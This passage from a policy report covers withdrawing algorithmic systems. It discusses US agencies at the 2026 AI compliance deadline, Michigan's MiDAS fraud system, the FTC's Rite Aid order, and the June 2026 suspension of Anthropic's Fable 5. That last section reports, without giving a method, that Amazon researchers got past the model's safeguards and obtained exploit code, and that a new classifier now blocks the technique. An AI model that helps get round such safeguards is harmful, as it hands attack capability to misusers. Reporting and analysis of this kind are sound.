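The samples probably also exaggerate the influence of the press. Suppose 200 organisations quietly drop a system after a bad test result, and 30 others drop one after a newspaper exposes it. Someone who searches newspapers might find all 30 but almost none of the 200, and conclude that publicity ends most systems, although it ended only 13% of these. Johnson and colleagues needed well-documented cases, and journalists produce much of the documentation. Essex Police's pause, which came after a study it had commissioned,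 went unreported for seven months. Amsterdam ended Smart Check on the results of its own pilot.

The cases aren't independent of each other either. Sixteen of the cases in Redden and colleagues' sample are decisions by government agencies to stop using facial recognition. Many of these followed years of campaigning and drew on the same research into racial and gender bias, so they are weaker evidence than 16 unrelated decisions would be.

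The stated reasons are uncertain too. Johnson and colleagues relied on public documents and suspect that some owners had other motives, such as cost or pressure from shareholders. An agency may also find it less embarrassing to say that a system didn't work than that it discriminated, which could inflate the figure in the first row of the table.

### US agencies at the April 2026 deadline

A deadline that applies to every system avoids some of these problems, because agencies have to act even if no one has complained. By 3 April 2026, US federal agencies had to follow the required practices for high-impact AI or stop using it, unless they had a waiver. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and checked their updated inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

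| Department or agency | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact uses, and retired four others or returned them to pre-deployment |
| State | Retired one high-impact use that had been in a pilot, and gave no appeal process for its other two |
| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short, without giving a number |
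| NASA | Said it had removed uses that fell short, but had not completed an independent review of its one high-impact use |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records management system, and had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Had published no update |

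The table contains five identifiable high-impact uses that agencies retired or pulled back, and three that they reclassified. FedScoop doesn't report that any of the five had failed a test. An agency might have stopped using a system because it was harmful, or because it wasn't worth the effort of completing the paperwork. An agency that returns a system to pre-deployment can also bring it back once it has met the requirements.

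Reclassification can be legitimate. The Energy Department's two uses were Microsoft's Copilot and Copilot Studio at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These are general office tools that plausibly weren't a principal basis for decisions about anyone. But the new label also exempted them from every required safeguard, so the department's reasons for the change matter too.

FedScoop describes only one waiver in use, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The Energy Department waived the independent review, although it had classified the tool as not high-impact and so shouldn't have needed a waiver. Agencies had little reason to seek waivers if they could reclassify a system or publish nothing.

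The departments that published nothing run some of the most intrusive systems. Homeland Security officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and match their faces against a database. FedScoop later reported that the department posted its updated inventory in July, more than three months late. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the FBI listed nine high-impact uses in the Justice Department's 2025 inventory, including facial recognition, but had not completed the required impact assessments.

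*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial register, compiles what 41 agencies have published about their AI systems. It lists 3,611 systems, 445 of them high-impact, and records an appeal process for only 16. Where that entry is blank, the public can't learn from the inventory how to appeal, though the safeguard may still exist.

### The order against Anthropic's newest models

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two general-purpose models days after their release. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against misuse, especially for hacking.

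On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it cut off access for everyone.

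Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the order's two stated legal grounds as a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule on exports that could reach foreign military intelligence. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic also said the letter gave no details of the security concern.

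A report by Amazon researchers appears to have triggered the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the researchers bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon alerted officials on the evening of 11 June and that at least five other companies called the administration. In *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026), Albergotti cites an unnamed source who gave a second reason for the order, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

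Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, gave the government's account to Congress in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the government makes its own assessments of such risks and pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but the article gives no results from any assessment. Other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and Kessler said they were not required to.

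### Who disputed the finding, and how access returned

Anthropic thought the Amazon finding was far too minor to justify a recall. It gave the exploitation task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration as Fable 5. Anthropic had shown the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions an ordinary defender would ask. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* described an open letter from 54 security professionals who wanted the order lifted. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reported about 100 signatories a day later.

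Administration officials gave a different account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. They said the workaround had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more powerful model, and that Anthropic had not taken their concerns seriously. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had given no details in their first call and had only asked the company to take the model down within 90 minutes.

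Anthropic had a strong interest in playing down the finding, but its account is more specific, and at least one outside expert who read the report agreed with Anthropic. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested the original and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, it's hard to argue that the original safeguards failed badly. Comparing the models' abilities would not resolve the separate suspicion about Chinese access.

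The Commerce Department restored access in two steps. On 26 June it let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. Its letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), credited Anthropic with "significant progress" but reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls entirely. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Users regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

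Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to some future models. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear which changes had addressed the department's concerns. No conditions for ending the suspension were published, so outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic met the government's requirements or the government changed its mind.

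Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for judging such workarounds. It would score how far a workaround takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack needs, and how easily others could find the technique. Anthropic says the Amazon finding would score very low on the first measure. This is unsurprising because Anthropic proposed the scale after the dispute, but an agreed scale would make future disagreements easier to settle.

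The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that the government had said in three earlier opinions that remote use of software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

### Keeping a fallback

Customers who lost Fable 5 could switch to Anthropic's older models, which the order did not affect, but a public body may have nothing to switch to. Johnson and colleagues found that after courts ruled against algorithms that assessed people's eligibility for benefits, officials scrambled to set up a new process and train human assessors. A badly planned withdrawal can harm people who depend on a service, as can the system itself.

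The benefits office's fallback is to let officials choose files by experience, as they did before. But if they haven't done so for three years, the experienced ones may have left. The office could preserve the skill by letting officials choose 200 of the 2,000 files it checks each year. They find errors in 20% of the files they choose, compared with 30% for the tool, so the office would find about 20 fewer errors a year. The loss would be smaller if those 200 files replaced the tool's weakest flags. The office could also keep comparing the officials' results with the tool's.

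A fallback needs money and staff as well as a written plan. The office should practise switching to it for a day or two each year and check that its payment software still works when no score arrives. The software might, for example, hold every application without a score in a queue that nobody reads.

### Notice and records

Staff need to know when the tool stops, what to do with open cases, and whether they may still look at old scores. Applicants with an open check need to know whether it will continue. Any other office that receives the scores has to stop using them too, which requires a list of everyone who gets them.

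People affected in the past are easier to overlook. Someone who lost her payments two years ago may not know that a tool picked her application, so a notice on the office's website won't help her much. The office should write to her to explain what happened, what she may be owed and how to get help. It shouldn't make her prove that the tool harmed her, since the office holds the evidence.

The office needs to keep that evidence after its contract with the provider ends. For each application, it needs the data as they stood when the tool scored them, the score, the threshold, the version of the tool, the letter, the official's decision and any later change. If the provider stores some of these, the contract should require it to hand them over in a usable format before closing the account. The office also needs either a working copy of the old tool or a promise from the provider to rerun cases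 on it. Otherwise, it may not be able to find out what score an applicant would have received with the correct data.

### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Reviewing past decisions is the most expensive part of a withdrawal, and organisations usually skip it. Johnson and colleagues found that most owners who abandoned an algorithm after using it did not reconsider the decisions it had influenced. Employers, for instance, did not look again at rejected CVs. Such a review can uncover a great deal of harm, as it did in Michigan.

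In 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to detect unemployment benefit fraud. When records didn't match, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, the system could treat that as grounds for finding fraud. The state then demanded repayment with penalties of up to four times the amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds. Redden and colleagues point out that the accused had to prove their innocence, and that false accusations led to bankruptcies, illness and family breakdown.

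The agency stopped using MiDAS for automated fraud decisions in 2015 and later reviewed 62,784 findings of fraud. Software alone had made 40,195 of them, and the agency found that 85% of these were wrong. Staff had some part in the other 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. The two groups together included about 44,000 false accusations. An often quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of 22,427 automated findings.

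Accusations were much less likely to be false when staff were involved, though nearly half still were. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the comparison doesn't measure how many errors they prevented. The agency could have found errors on this scale very early by checking a small random sample. If 85% of findings are wrong, a sample of 20 would contain about 17 wrong ones.

In October 2022, seven years after the automated decisions stopped, Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action by people whose money it had wrongly seized.

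### Deciding which past decisions to reopen

The benefits office could make its review much smaller by starting with the people who suffered most. Suppose it withdraws the tool after three years and 6,000 flags. If 5% of flagged applicants miss the 14-day deadline, whether or not their application contains an error, about 100 people a year lose their payments. Of the 300 people affected over three years, about 210 had made no material error, and the other 90 might still be entitled to a smaller payment. Reviewing all 300 cases at three hours each would take 900 hours.

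The office should pay back what it owes and consider compensation for costs such as rent arrears. The remaining needless checks, almost 4,000 over three years, mostly caused delay and worry. For most of the people affected by these checks, an apology may be enough, along with a simple way to report a more serious loss.

A few organisations have corrected decisions for everyone affected. After protests in 2020, British exam boards scrapped grades that an algorithm had adjusted and used teachers' assessments instead. The Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family falsely accused of benefits fraud, according to Johnson and colleagues. Redress that depends on suing, by contrast, tends to leave out people without a lawyer. In Arkansas, a settlement over home care cuts gave $460,000 to three people and nothing to hundreds of others in a similar position.

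### The Rite Aid order

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, imposed conditions on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid that cover much of what a withdrawal should include. Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, after which staff followed customers, searched them or told them to leave. It also alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or tracked its error rate afterwards.

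The settlement announced in December 2023 bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Johnson and colleagues count this ban among the few forced by a regulator. The company must also delete the photographs it collected and any algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same. If it later uses a similar system, it must tell customers when it adds them to a database or acts against them because of a match, and must investigate their complaints.

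Rite Aid said it had already switched off its facial recognition system in 2020, when a Reuters investigation exposed it, so the order did not end the system's use. But the ban prevents the company from starting again, which a voluntary decision would not.

The duty to delete can conflict with the need to preserve records. Deleting the photographs stops anyone from misusing them, but it could also destroy evidence a customer needs to prove a false match. Before deleting anything, an organisation should identify the people affected, tell them and give them time to request their records. If it still needs evidence for open complaints, it could give a sealed copy to an independent body and delete everything else.

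Deleting the algorithm also prevents the provider from selling it elsewhere. A month after Los Angeles police stopped using the predictive policing software PredPol, the company behind it changed its name to Geolitica. It still had contracts with other cities, and SoundThinking, another police technology company, bought some of its intellectual property in 2023. A deployer usually can't make a provider delete its product, but it can publish the test results that led to the withdrawal. If the benefits office published its results, every other office with the same tool could check its own false positive rate for people with several weekly-paid jobs.
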